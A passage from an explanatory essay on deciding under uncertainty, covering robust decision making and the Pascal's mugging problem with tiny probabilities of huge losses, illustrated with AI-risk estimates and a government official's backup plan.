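With this approach, analysts start with a policy and search for futures in which it would fail, rather than writing a story and asking how the policy would fare in it. Each scenario describes the conditions for failure, such as "disaster is more than 10% likely and the manual equipment doesn't work", and includes only details that matter to the decision.

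Real policies depend on more than one uncertainty, so testing each separately can give the wrong answer. A researcher at Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy group, gives the example of someone who would prefer AGI to arrive in about 20 years rather than about five. But the same person might prefer it sooner if making AI safe turned out to be easy, because the benefits would arrive earlier. One study of European competition law mostly considered its uncertainties one at a time because they had 486 possible combinations, too many to test by hand. A computer can test all 486 if the analysts have a reasonable model of how each policy works.

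Convergence Analysis also notes that a strategy will probably work in some scenarios but not others, so planners still have to judge which group of scenarios is more likely. Even with robust decision making, the official had to decide whether a 20% chance was credible enough to test. The method helped because she only had to judge whether the chance was above 10%, which is easier than choosing an exact figure.

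### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Using expected value can lead to strange conclusions when a possible loss is enormous. Klein describes the reasoning that leads some people to focus on AI in his introduction to The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*. If all the people who could ever live matter morally, even slightly improving their chances seems to be worth a great deal.

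Suppose a campaigner values everything humanity would lose by dying out at £10 billion billion. He asks a government official for £2 billion to lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The expected benefit is £10 billion, five times the cost. If the official objects that the project is a thousand times less effective than claimed, the campaigner can count more future generations until the expected benefit exceeds the cost again. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an astronomical reward. However unlikely that is, he can make up for it by promising more.

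This objection doesn't apply to the official's backup, because she is considering a 5% chance of an ordinary kind of loss. Many people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are also well above one in a billion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for instance, the median expert gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 even if AI progress is slow until 2030.

The objection is stronger against a single small project, because the risk may be 5% while the project reduces it by only one in a billion. One reply is that many small contributions can add up, as votes do in an election. This works if there is good reason to think the projects together would noticeably reduce the risk. If nobody can explain how they would, pointing to a million of them doesn't answer the objection.

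Another reply is that a larger promise should be harder to believe. If the stranger promises ten times as much but his promise becomes a hundred times less likely to be kept, the expected value of his offer falls. But probabilities don't have to fall that fast. A disaster that would kill ten times as many people isn't always a hundred times less likely.

A project expected to reduce a risk very slightly could also increase it. For example, slowing a careful AI company might give a careless one the lead. If the claimed reduction in risk is one in a billion, nobody can know that the project won't also add two in a billion. This is less of a concern for the official, because trained staff and manual equipment are much more likely to help during a failure than to cause one.

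Some people would ignore any probability below a threshold, such as one in a million. This rule lets them refuse the mugger, but it fails when one outcome is split into many detailed stories. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance and an author divides it into 20,000 equally likely versions, each with its own date and cause. Each version has a chance of one in two million, so someone who applied the threshold to each would ignore the whole 1%. The length of time also matters, and Convergence Analysis points out that a 1% risk every year adds up to about 63% over a century. A risk that seems negligible for one day may be serious over a decade. Anyone who uses a threshold should therefore apply it to a whole class of outcomes over the period that the decision affects.
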